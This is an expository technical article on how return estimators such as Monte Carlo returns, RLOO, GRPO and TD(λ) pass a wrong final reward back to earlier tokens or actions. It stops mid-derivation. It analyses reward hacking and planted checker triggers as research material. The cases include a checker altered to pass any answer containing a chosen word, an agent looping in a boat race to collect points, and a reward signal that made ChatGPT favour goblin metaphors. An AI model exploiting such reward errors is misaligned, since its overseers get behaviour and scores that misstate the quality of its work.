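# How the choice of return estimator spreads a wrong final reward to earlier actions

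## What happens to earlier actions when the final reward is wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that higher rewards become more common. In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, such as when a chess game is won or lost, or when a program passes or fails its tests. The algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and behavioural psychologists had earlier called it the distal reward problem, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

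If a faulty test suite passes a broken program, every action that went into the program receives a share of the undeserved reward. The size of each share depends on the return estimator, the rule that combines observed rewards (and often predictions of future reward) into a learning signal for each step. Several estimators are in common use, and they spread the same wrong reward quite differently.

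### Episodes, policies and the update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The state is the room temperature, the actions are switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, so the temperature swings wildly until training makes sensible actions more likely. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

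Number the actions of an episode from t = 1 to T, and let r_t be the reward that follows action t. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; at γ = 1, all rewards count equally. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the expected return after taking that action in state s, minus V(s). Suppose that, under the current policy, 30 out of 100 episodes from a state end with a final reward of 1, and the others end with 0. With γ = 1, V(s) is 0.3. If an action raises the success rate to 50 out of 100, its advantage is 0.2.

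Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return. They estimate that direction by averaging the following quantity over sampled episodes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. The multiplier Â_t is the estimated advantage. The update makes the action more likely if Â_t is positive and less likely if it is negative, and doubling Â_t doubles the update. The log-probability gradient doesn't contain the rewards, so an error in the final reward can affect the update for an early action only through Â_t.

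There is some freedom in choosing the multiplier. Schulman and colleagues list several choices that leave the expected gradient unchanged, among them the total reward of the episode, the reward that follows the action, and the true advantage. The true advantage gives almost the lowest variance, but nobody knows it, so the algorithm has to estimate it. A common first step is to subtract a baseline from the return, meaning a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. The subtraction costs nothing on average, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

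$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The usual baseline is an estimate of V(s), and the learned model that supplies this estimate is the critic.

### A language model as the agent

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in terms of actions, states and rewards. The action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so each action adds a token to the state. Every reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the response. The model then receives a score for the whole text, with no discount. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a checker that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs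 a program against tests.

Lambert describes an alternative view in which the whole response counts as one action, so there are no earlier actions for a wrong final reward to affect. The update still multiplies each token's log-probability by a number, and implementations differ on what that number should be. Methods without a critic use the same multiplier for every token in a response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, usually gives each token its own multiplier. It computes these multipliers from a critic using generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of later prediction errors.

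Fine-tuning with PPO often subtracts a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model, so the final score is not always the only reward. This section ignores that penalty, which, according to Lambert, many training runs aimed at reasoning now omit.

### Random, constant and exploitable errors

Let ε be the reward error: the reported final reward minus the reward that should have come. An advantage is a difference between two expected returns, and the error adds to both of them. With γ = 1, then, the advantage under the reported reward differs from the advantage under the true reward by

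$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid s_t]$$

A wrong final reward distorts an action's advantage only if taking that action changes the expected error, so the kind of error matters at least as much as its size.

A random reward error averages to zero over repeated episodes from the same state and action, so both expectations above are zero. For example, a judge model may score the same response a little higher on one reading and a little lower on the next, with no bias in either direction. The error still affects each individual episode, because the algorithm receives a single draw of it and passes that draw back to the actions in that response.

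The literature on answer checkers uses "random" more loosely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues apply the word to verdicts that flip with a fixed probability whatever the response contains. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the checker as a noisy channel with one rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting right ones. Flips of this sort do not average to zero for a given response, since a flip can only raise the reward of a wrong answer and only lower that of a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the expected reported reward as

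$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where r* is the correct reward (0 or 1), ρ⁺ the rate of false acceptances and ρ⁻ the rate of false rejections. Take rates of 10% and 20%. Wrong answers then average 0.1 and right answers 0.8, a gap of 0.7 where there should be a gap of 1. So the flips amount to a constant lift of 0.1, a learning signal at 70% of its proper strength, and a remainder that really does average to zero. Right answers stay ahead of wrong ones as long as the two rates sum to less than 1.

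A constant systematic error shifts every reward by the same amount. A reward model that scores every response 0.3 too high still ranks the responses correctly. Both expectations equal 0.3, so their difference is zero, by the same algebra that makes baselines harmless. When a checker rejects every response to a question because its answer key is wrong, the error varies with the response. It is −1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which leaves no signal from which to learn that question.

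Han and Hu point out that a constant shift in the reward is guaranteed to cancel only if the responses come from the policy under training, or if the algorithm corrects exactly for the difference. Large training systems usually generate text with a separate engine, whose token probabilities differ slightly, or with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. They correct for this by weighting each sample by a ratio of probabilities, then truncate or clip the ratio to limit its size. After clipping, the weighted log-probability gradients no longer average to zero, so a constant shift in the reward can change the average update. Subtracting the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt removes the shift, because the mean shifts by the same amount.

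An exploitable error is a systematic error that the policy's actions can make more frequent. For example, a runner might notice that the timekeeper cannot see the far bend and cut across the grass. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting a high reward while losing every race.

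In a language-model example, Egashira and colleagues altered a checker of arithmetic answers to mark any response containing a chosen word, such as "Certainly" or "python", as correct. A token that makes the chosen word more likely to appear raises the expected error in the final reward. This raises the token's advantage under the reported reward, so the update makes the token more likely and the error more frequent in the next batch. Such triggers can also exist without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi cite judge models that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

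Something similar happened in ChatGPT, a deployed product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of those mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the "goblin-affine reward signal" from training.

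Systematic errors can also make the reward too low. For example, a checker that compares strings may accept "0.5" and reject "1/2". The update will then discourage fractions even though both answers are correct, and the policy can learn to avoid them.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

The formal statement of the problem comes from Everitt and colleagues. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from state to state, and a reward function. To this they add a corruption function C. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

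$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the paper's household example, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves it unchanged in all other states. For a language model, the relevant state is the finished response. With the "python" trigger, C turns a reward of 0 into 1 for any response that contains the word.

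The model assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. Reward and corruption depend only on the state, which loses little generality because the state can be defined to include the action. The corruption function is fixed, deterministic and unknown to the agent. The same state therefore always yields the same observed reward, so the model as it stands doesn't cover a checker that flips at random. Everitt and colleagues deliberately chose the harder problem, because most reinforcement learning methods already allow for noisy rewards, while a corrupted reward can be off on average. They also considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but dropped the idea because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

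If any true reward function can go with any corruption function, no policy can guarantee a worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption undoes the inversion. Both environments produce the same observations, but behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. A return estimator works from those observations, so it would assign the same credit in both. Changing the estimator can change which earlier actions a wrong reward affects, but it can't help detect that the reward is wrong. To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

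This framework scores whole policies by the true reward they forgo, so it doesn't cover credit assignment. How a corrupted final reward spreads to earlier actions depends on the return estimator.

### Estimator bias is a different error

Return estimators introduce errors even when the reward is correct. An estimate based on a few sampled episodes varies from sample to sample, and Schulman and colleagues explain that this variance grows with episode length because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. The common remedy is bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards after a later state with the critic's estimate of that state's value. This reduces variance, but an inaccurate critic biases the estimate, so that its average differs from the quantity it estimates. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because more episodes reduce variance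 but a biased estimator can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

The distance between an estimated advantage and the true one therefore has three parts:

$$\hat A_t - A^{\text{true}} = \underbrace{(\hat A_t - \mathbb{E}\hat A_t)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}\hat A_t - A^{\text{reported}})}_{\text{estimator bias}} + \underbrace{(A^{\text{reported}} - A^{\text{true}})}_{\text{reward error}}$$

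The averages are over episodes that pass through the same state and action. Only the last part involves the correct reward, and it is the same for every estimator. An unbiased estimator reproduces the full advantage under the reported reward, including the mistake. A biased estimator may weaken the mistake's effect on early actions, but with the critic held fixed, it would weaken the effect of a correct reward by the same factor. A bias that is equal for all actions in a state does no harm, for the same reason that a baseline does none.

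### Ten actions and one wrong reward

To compare the estimators, suppose a language model answers an arithmetic question in ten tokens, so T = 10. The answer is wrong, so the true reward is 0, but the checker accepts it and gives a reward of 1. The reward error is therefore ε = 1. There is no discount (γ = 1). The critic is untrained and estimates a value of 0 for every state, and V(s_{11}) = 0 because the episode is over.

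If the checker had been right, every reward and prediction in the episode would have been 0, and any of the usual estimators would have given each action a credit of exactly 0. Any nonzero credit therefore comes entirely from the error. Two parameters, γ and λ, can shrink the error as it spreads to earlier actions. Setting γ to 1 removes its effect, leaving only λ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much an estimator relies on observed rewards rather than on the critic.

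*OPPO* (2026), a paper on token-level credit, treats the final reward minus the value of the starting state as a budget to distribute over the T positions. In the example, the budget is 1, and all of it comes from the wrong reward. The credit an estimator assigns need not add up to this budget or fall near the token where the answer went wrong. The first token is nine steps before the end (n = 9) and may have nothing to do with the error. For example, it may be the opening word of a sentence or a correctly copied digit. How much credit it receives depends on the estimator.

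## How do Monte Carlo returns pass a wrong final reward back?

A Monte Carlo return is the sum of the rewards that an episode actually paid, with no predictions mixed in. The algorithm lets the episode finish and then computes a return for every action. If the terminal reward R is the only reward, the sum has a single term. With R* for the correct reward,

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R = \gamma^{n}(R^* + \varepsilon)$$

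The return of an action n steps before the end therefore contains an error of γⁿε. At γ = 1, every return contains the full error ε, however long the episode is. In the running example, all ten tokens receive +1. These credits add up to 10, although the wrong reward was only 1. All of them are applied in the first update after the episode.

Discounting would reduce how much of the wrong reward reaches early actions. With γ = 0.9 and a ten-token response, the last token would still receive +1, but the first would receive only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ = 0.99, an action a thousand steps before the end would receive about 0.00004. Correct rewards would shrink by the same factor, so the policy would also learn very little from them about early actions. Language-model training normally sets γ to 1 because, as Lambert explains, it optimizes the response as a whole rather than individual tokens.

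### What a baseline and more episodes can remove

If the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 0.3 from every return in the example, each token's credit falls from +1 to +0.7. A correct verdict would have given −0.3, so the wrong verdict still adds 1 to each token's credit.

The same holds for the average update. For the action at step t, the expected gradient splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^n R^* \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^n \varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

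The baseline term is zero by the identity given earlier, and the error term doesn't contain b. A better baseline makes the updates less noisy, but even a perfect one doesn't change a systematic error.

More episodes do help against random errors. Take N independent episodes that pass through the same state and action, at γ = 1, and let their reward errors have mean μ and variance σ². The expected square of the average error is

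$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i\Big)^2\Big] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If a judge model's scores scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over 100 episodes reduces the typical error to 0.05. If the judge overrates a certain phrase by 0.2, averaging doesn't reduce that error, even over a million episodes. Longer responses don't help average out the random error either, because a response of 10,000 tokens repeats a single draw of the error 10,000 times.

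### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE is the oldest Monte Carlo method now used on language models. Its multiplier for each action is the return minus a baseline, Â_t = G_t − b(s_t).

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier, the reward minus a baseline (R − b). The baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, so a wrong reward also affects the baseline for later prompts, although after a thousand rewards its weight in the average is only a thousandth.

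REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other K − 1:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

Here R̄ is the average over all K responses. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses this estimator to train research agents and gives every action in an agent's run the same advantage.

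Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Every token of response i again receives the same number. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for omitting the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to make one accurate at every token when only the last token has a score. The paper's runs sampled 64 responses per question.

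*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by (K − 1)/K, a constant factor that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for.

### Eight wrong answers, one of them accepted

Let a model answer a hard question eight times and get it wrong every time. A checker without errors gives eight zeros. The mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the question has no effect on the model. (GRPO implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

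If the checker accepts one of the eight responses by mistake, the mean reward becomes 1/8 and the standard deviation √7/8, or 0.33. GRPO gives the accepted response an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = +2.65 and each of the others −0.125/0.33 = −0.38. RLOO gives +1 and −1/7, or −0.14. The GRPO figures use the standard deviation that divides by K, as the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Dividing by K − 1 instead gives +2.47 and −0.35.

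| Eight responses | Credit goes to | REINFORCE, no baseline | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no checker error | each response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong, one accepted | the accepted response | +1 | +1 | +2.65 |
| | each of the other seven | 0 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| One right, no checker error | the right response | +1 | +1 | +2.65 |
| | each of the other seven | 0 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| One right, one wrong response accepted | the right response | +1 | +0.86 | +1.73 |
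| | the accepted wrong response | +1 | +0.86 | +1.73 |
| | each of the other six | 0 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

A lone false success gets the same advantage as a lone real one. The error also affects responses that the checker scored correctly. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and one is marked correct, the other seven, which should have had no effect, now push the model away from producing them. If the group contains a right answer, the false success reduces its advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) attributes this to the advantages in a group summing to zero, so raising one must lower others.

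In RLOO, a wrong reward for one response also changes the baselines of the other responses, which adds noise to their gradients but no bias. Each response's baseline depends only on the other responses, which the model samples independently, so the baseline drops out of the expected gradient even when it contains errors. The error still changes the update for that batch. GRPO lacks this guarantee because it divides each response's centered reward by a standard deviation that depends on that same reward.

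Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the resulting update. For rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update for one prompt is

$$\sigma_R\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where σ_R is the group's standard deviation and the two terms in brackets are the average log-probability gradients of the accepted and the rejected responses. With one false acceptance, the accepted side consists entirely of a wrong answer. The multiplier is 0.33, against a maximum of 0.5 for a group that splits four to four, so the mistake produces an update with two thirds of the largest possible weight. Without the division the multiplier is σ_R², which puts the mistake at 44% of the maximum.

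A single mistake carries less weight in a larger group, but its weight falls more slowly under GRPO than under RLOO. With 64 responses, a lone false success receives an advantage of √63, or about +7.9, under GRPO and still +1 under RLOO. After averaging over the group, its weight is 0.12 under GRPO and 0.016 under RLOO, compared with 0.33 and 0.125 in a group of 8. A checker with a fixed error rate will also make more mistakes in a larger group.

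### Hard questions attract the errors

A group is unanimous when its responses are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates. These groups should produce no update, but a single wrong verdict makes a group produce one. If a checker accepts wrong answers 10% of the time, independently for each response, 57% of all-wrong groups of eight will contain at least one false acceptance. In an all-correct group of eight, one false rejection gives the rejected answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each.

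Some training systems save computation by discarding groups in which every answer gets the same reward, as in the dynamic sampling of DAPO, another GRPO variant. If the model never solves a question, the only groups kept are those in which the checker made a mistake. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that keeping only mixed groups biases the advantages even when the checker is perfect, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the true success rate is 1%, every group of eight that is kept has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%.

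GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes matters worse by giving more weight to groups in which almost all answers get the same reward, an effect also described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math the division raises the share of the learning signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Accepted answers are also least trustworthy on very hard problems. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, 11% of the accepted answers are wrong on a question that the model solves half the time, compared with 70% on a question that it solves 5% of the time.

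There is a good argument for keeping the division if the checker seldom accepts wrong answers. Lambert points out that dropping it also reduces the weight of questions on which only one or two responses succeed, and those rare successes may be the most useful thing a model can learn from. But at a 10% false-acceptance rate, most of those rare successes are wrong answers that the checker accepted.

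### Random errors that GRPO does not average out

The σ²/N rule assumes that an error changes the credit in proportion to the error's size. GRPO violates this assumption because the error also changes the number the credit is divided by. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show a possible consequence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained models to state the probability of an event, sampled one outcome, and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model had given that outcome. None of these rewards is wrong, but each varies randomly around its expected value, much like a correct reward plus a random error.

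Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group consists of two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction scores 0.12 better than the 0.8 prediction if the event happens and 0.69 worse if it doesn't, so its average score is lower, as it should be. But in a group of two, GRPO gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the gap. The overconfident prediction therefore receives +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6.

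In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test, with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest available probability. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.24 for GRPO, but less than 0.01 for RLOO, for PPO with Monte Carlo returns, and for GRPO without the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments and found the same pattern, with a gap of 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the others. These tests show that the division can turn zero-mean noise into a bias. They don't show how large the bias would be for a particular checker, because one outcome scored the whole group in the tests, while a checker may err separately on each response.

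### What a single number per response loses

Mishra and colleagues describe GRPO as assigning credit between responses but not within them. Correct steps can therefore be penalized even when the verdict is right. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the example of a solution that sets up a problem correctly but goes wrong in its last step, where the correct steps receive the same penalty as the wrong one. *TACO* (2026), on agents that use tools, notes that a correct early tool call is penalized whenever a later call spoils the answer. When a wrong answer is accepted, the mistake that made it wrong earns as much reward as the correct steps before it.

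Comparing responses can still give individual tokens different net credit. Suppose all eight responses begin with the same token. It receives +2.65 once and −0.38 seven times, which sums to zero, so the false acceptance doesn't change that token's probability. If three of the others share the accepted response's next token, that token's net credit is 2.65 − 3 × 0.38, or about +1.5. Once the accepted response has diverged from all the others, its tokens receive the full +2.65, so the error mostly reinforces the tokens that set it apart. RLOO's credits cancel in the same way. The first token of the running example received +1 because that example had a single response and a baseline of 0.

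Those choices may be unrelated to the mistake. The accepted response may have first differed from the others at a harmless "So" or "First", and every token after that point receives the full reward for the wrong answer. More samples would correct this on average, but a language model rarely produces the same fifty-token opening twice, so late in a response there are hardly any other samples with the same opening to compare.

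The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so contributions to a shared opening no longer cancel when the lengths differ. If the accepted response has ten tokens and the other seven have twenty, the first token they share receives a net +0.13 instead of zero. A false acceptance reinforces each token of a short response more than each token of a long one. Longer rejected responses also receive a smaller penalty per token, a bias that *What Broke & Why* also describes. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and by the standard deviation, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that incorrect responses are much shorter as a result.

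How much the shared number reduces accuracy is less clear than the examples suggest. Singh and colleagues found that giving each step separate credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GRPO after the same number of updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But it was 14.3 points less accurate when both methods could generate the same number of tokens, because it used some of its tokens to sample extra continuations for estimating the credit.

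### How full Monte Carlo returns compare with bootstrapping

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether it helps to send the whole final reward to every token. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, setting λ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. At λ = 1 the multiplier is the Monte Carlo return minus the critic's baseline, while lower settings rely more on the critic's predictions. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ fell. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so variance is a smaller problem than in robotics or games, and accepting a critic's bias to reduce it brings little benefit.

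The reward model that scored λ = 1 highest also supplied the training signal. If that model overrates some kinds of response, an estimator that passes its errors back in full would also score higher. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of over-optimization, but they did use GPT-4 as a separate judge for their main methods. GPT-4 rated the λ = 1 policy gradient, which they ran without PPO's clipping, above the reference answer in 52.3% of cases, against 32.0% for PPO. However, the PPO model's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1, so the gap may have causes other than λ. The gap was much smaller, 70.4% to 67.6%, in a summarization task with a different base model.

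## How do TD(λ) and eligibility traces change when and where the error arrives?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the value estimate of each state by comparing it with the estimate for a later state, without waiting for the reward at the end of the episode. A wrong final reward therefore directly changes only the values of states near the end. The error reaches earlier states through the values in between, over many episodes.

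The quantities that change here are the estimated values V(s), which a policy-gradient method would use as its critic.

### TD(0), multi-step returns and the λ-return

TD(0), the simplest version, makes one update after each action:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The TD error δ_t is the gap between the old prediction and a new one based on slightly more information. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. In the running example, a checker gives a reward of 1 to a wrong ten-token answer, and every value starts at 0. The first nine TD errors are 0 and the last is 1. TD(0) raises V(s_{10}) by α and leaves the other nine values at 0, whereas a Monte Carlo update raises all ten by α.

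A k-step return uses k observed rewards before it bootstraps. (Textbooks usually call it an n-step return, but n already stands for the distance from the end.)

$$G_t^{(k)} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i} \;+\; \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k})$$

If k is larger than the number of remaining rewards, the k-step return is the Monte Carlo return. With a single reward at the end, the k-step return contains that reward only for the last k actions. At k = 3 and γ = 1, the last three states of the example receive the full error at once, and the first seven receive none of it.

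The λ-return replaces this sharp cutoff with a gradual one by averaging the returns of all lengths:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1} G_t^{(k)} + \lambda^{n} G_t$$

The weights add up to 1. Only the last term contains the final reward, so a state n steps before the last receives an error of (γλ)ⁿε at once. For the first token of the example, that is 63% of the error at λ = 0.95 and 0.2% at λ = 0.5. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo return.

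### Eligibility traces, and why the two views agree

An algorithm that computes λ-returns has to wait for the end of the episode. TD(λ) avoids the wait by keeping an eligibility trace e(s) for each state. The trace rises by 1 whenever the agent visits the state and fades by a factor of γλ at every step:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbb{1}[s = s_t]$$

The last term is 1 if s is the present state and 0 otherwise. After each action, the algorithm computes one TD error and changes every state in proportion to its trace:

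$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

When the wrong reward arrives in the example, the last state has a trace of 1, the state before it has a trace of λ, and the first state has a trace of λ⁹. The final TD error of 1 therefore raises their values by α, αλ and αλ⁹, the same amounts as λ-returns would.

Researchers call the λ-return the forward view of TD(λ) and the trace the backward view. *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) treats the forward view as the explanation of why TD(λ) learns quickly. To see why the two agree in general, first write the λ-return in terms of the next one:

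$$G_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

Subtracting V(s_t) from both sides and rearranging gives

$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\big[G_{t+1}^{\lambda} - V(s_{t+1})\big] = \sum_{j=0}^{n} (\gamma\lambda)^j\, \delta_{t+j}$$

where the last step applies the same rule repeatedly until the episode ends. Now consider the trace. A visit at step t adds 1 to the state's trace, and j steps later (γλ)ʲ of that remains. The visit therefore changes the state's value by α times the sum of (γλ)ʲδ_{t+j}, which is α times the expression above. GAE uses this same weighted sum of TD errors as its advantage estimate, and GRPO-λ, a GRPO variant, uses traces without a critic.

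The two views agree exactly if α, γ and λ are constant and the algorithm adds up all changes during the episode and applies them at the end. If it applies them immediately, the views still agree exactly for a table of values as long as no state occurs twice in an episode. This is because the TD error at step t uses only the values V(s_t) and V(s_{t+1}), which no earlier step of that episode has changed. Immediate updates can make the two views differ if states recur or if a neural network shares parameters across states.

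### One wrong reward on a single path

The λ-return determines how much of the error arrives immediately. We can follow the rest using an agent that visits the same T states in the same order in every episode. One episode ends with a wrong reward, and all later ones end with the correct reward.

The results for this chain follow from the update rules above and do not come from a paper. They assume a fixed policy, a separate table entry for each state, no discount (γ = 1) and a constant step size. They also assume that states are updated in forward order, so each state learns from the value its successor had before the episode began.

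Let x_n(m) be the amount by which the mistake has shifted the value of the state n steps before the last, after m correct episodes. The correct reward and the starting values affect the values with and without the mistake equally, so they drop out. Under Monte Carlo, every state moves at once and then recovers at the same rate:

$$x_n(m) = \alpha\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha)^m$$

Under TD(0), only the last state moves at first, by αε. In each correct episode, every state keeps a fraction 1 − α of its own shift and adds a fraction α of its successor's:

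$$x_n(m+1) = (1-\alpha)\,x_n(m) + \alpha\, x_{n-1}(m)$$

The solution is

$$x_n(m) = \alpha\varepsilon \binom{m}{n}\alpha^n (1-\alpha)^{m-n}$$

Apart from the factor αε, this is the probability of getting exactly n heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Each head corresponds to the error moving back one state. The error doesn't reach a state n steps before the last until the nth correct episode, and the shift in that state's value peaks after about n/α episodes.

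For α = 0.5 and n = 4, the error peaks at 0.137ε after seven correct episodes and is the same after eight. Monte Carlo would have shifted the same state's value by 0.5ε immediately. For long chains the peak is roughly αε/√(2πn(1−α)), so a state four times as far from the end has a peak about half as high.

TD(λ) shifts each state by αελⁿ in the wrong episode. In later episodes it passes back shifts from all the states between that one and the end:

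$$x_n(m+1) = (1-\alpha)\,x_n(m) + \alpha(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}x_{n-k}(m)$$

The table covers the state four steps before the last, with ε = 1 and α = 0.5. The average delay is the mean episode number, weighted by the shift in each episode.

| Method | Wrong episode | After 2 correct episodes | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 | Average delay | Sum over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
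| Monte Carlo (λ = 1) | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 1 episode | 1 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 1.8 episodes | 1 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 5 episodes | 1 |
| TD(0) | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.137 | 0.060 | 9 episodes | 1 |

The average delay has a simple formula:

$$\text{average delay} = \frac{1-\alpha + n(1-\lambda)}{\alpha}$$

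Each extra step from the end adds (1 − λ)/α episodes to a state's average delay. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.95, the average delay is 13.5 episodes for a state 9 steps before the last and about 508 episodes for a state 999 steps before the last. Under Monte Carlo, it is 9 episodes for both.

The order of updates also affects when the error arrives. If the algorithm processes the finished episode from the last state to the first, each update uses the updated value of the next state. TD(0) then shifts a state n steps before the last by αⁿ⁺¹ε in the same episode as the wrong reward. On this chain, its shifts equal those of forward-order TD(λ) with λ = α, so the λ = 0.5 row of the table also describes TD(0) in reverse order.

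### Every λ delivers the same total

Each row of the table sums to 1, the size of the error, and this holds for every λ and every state. Let S_n be the sum of x_n(m) over the wrong episode and all later ones. Adding up the recursion for TD(λ) over all episodes and dividing by α gives

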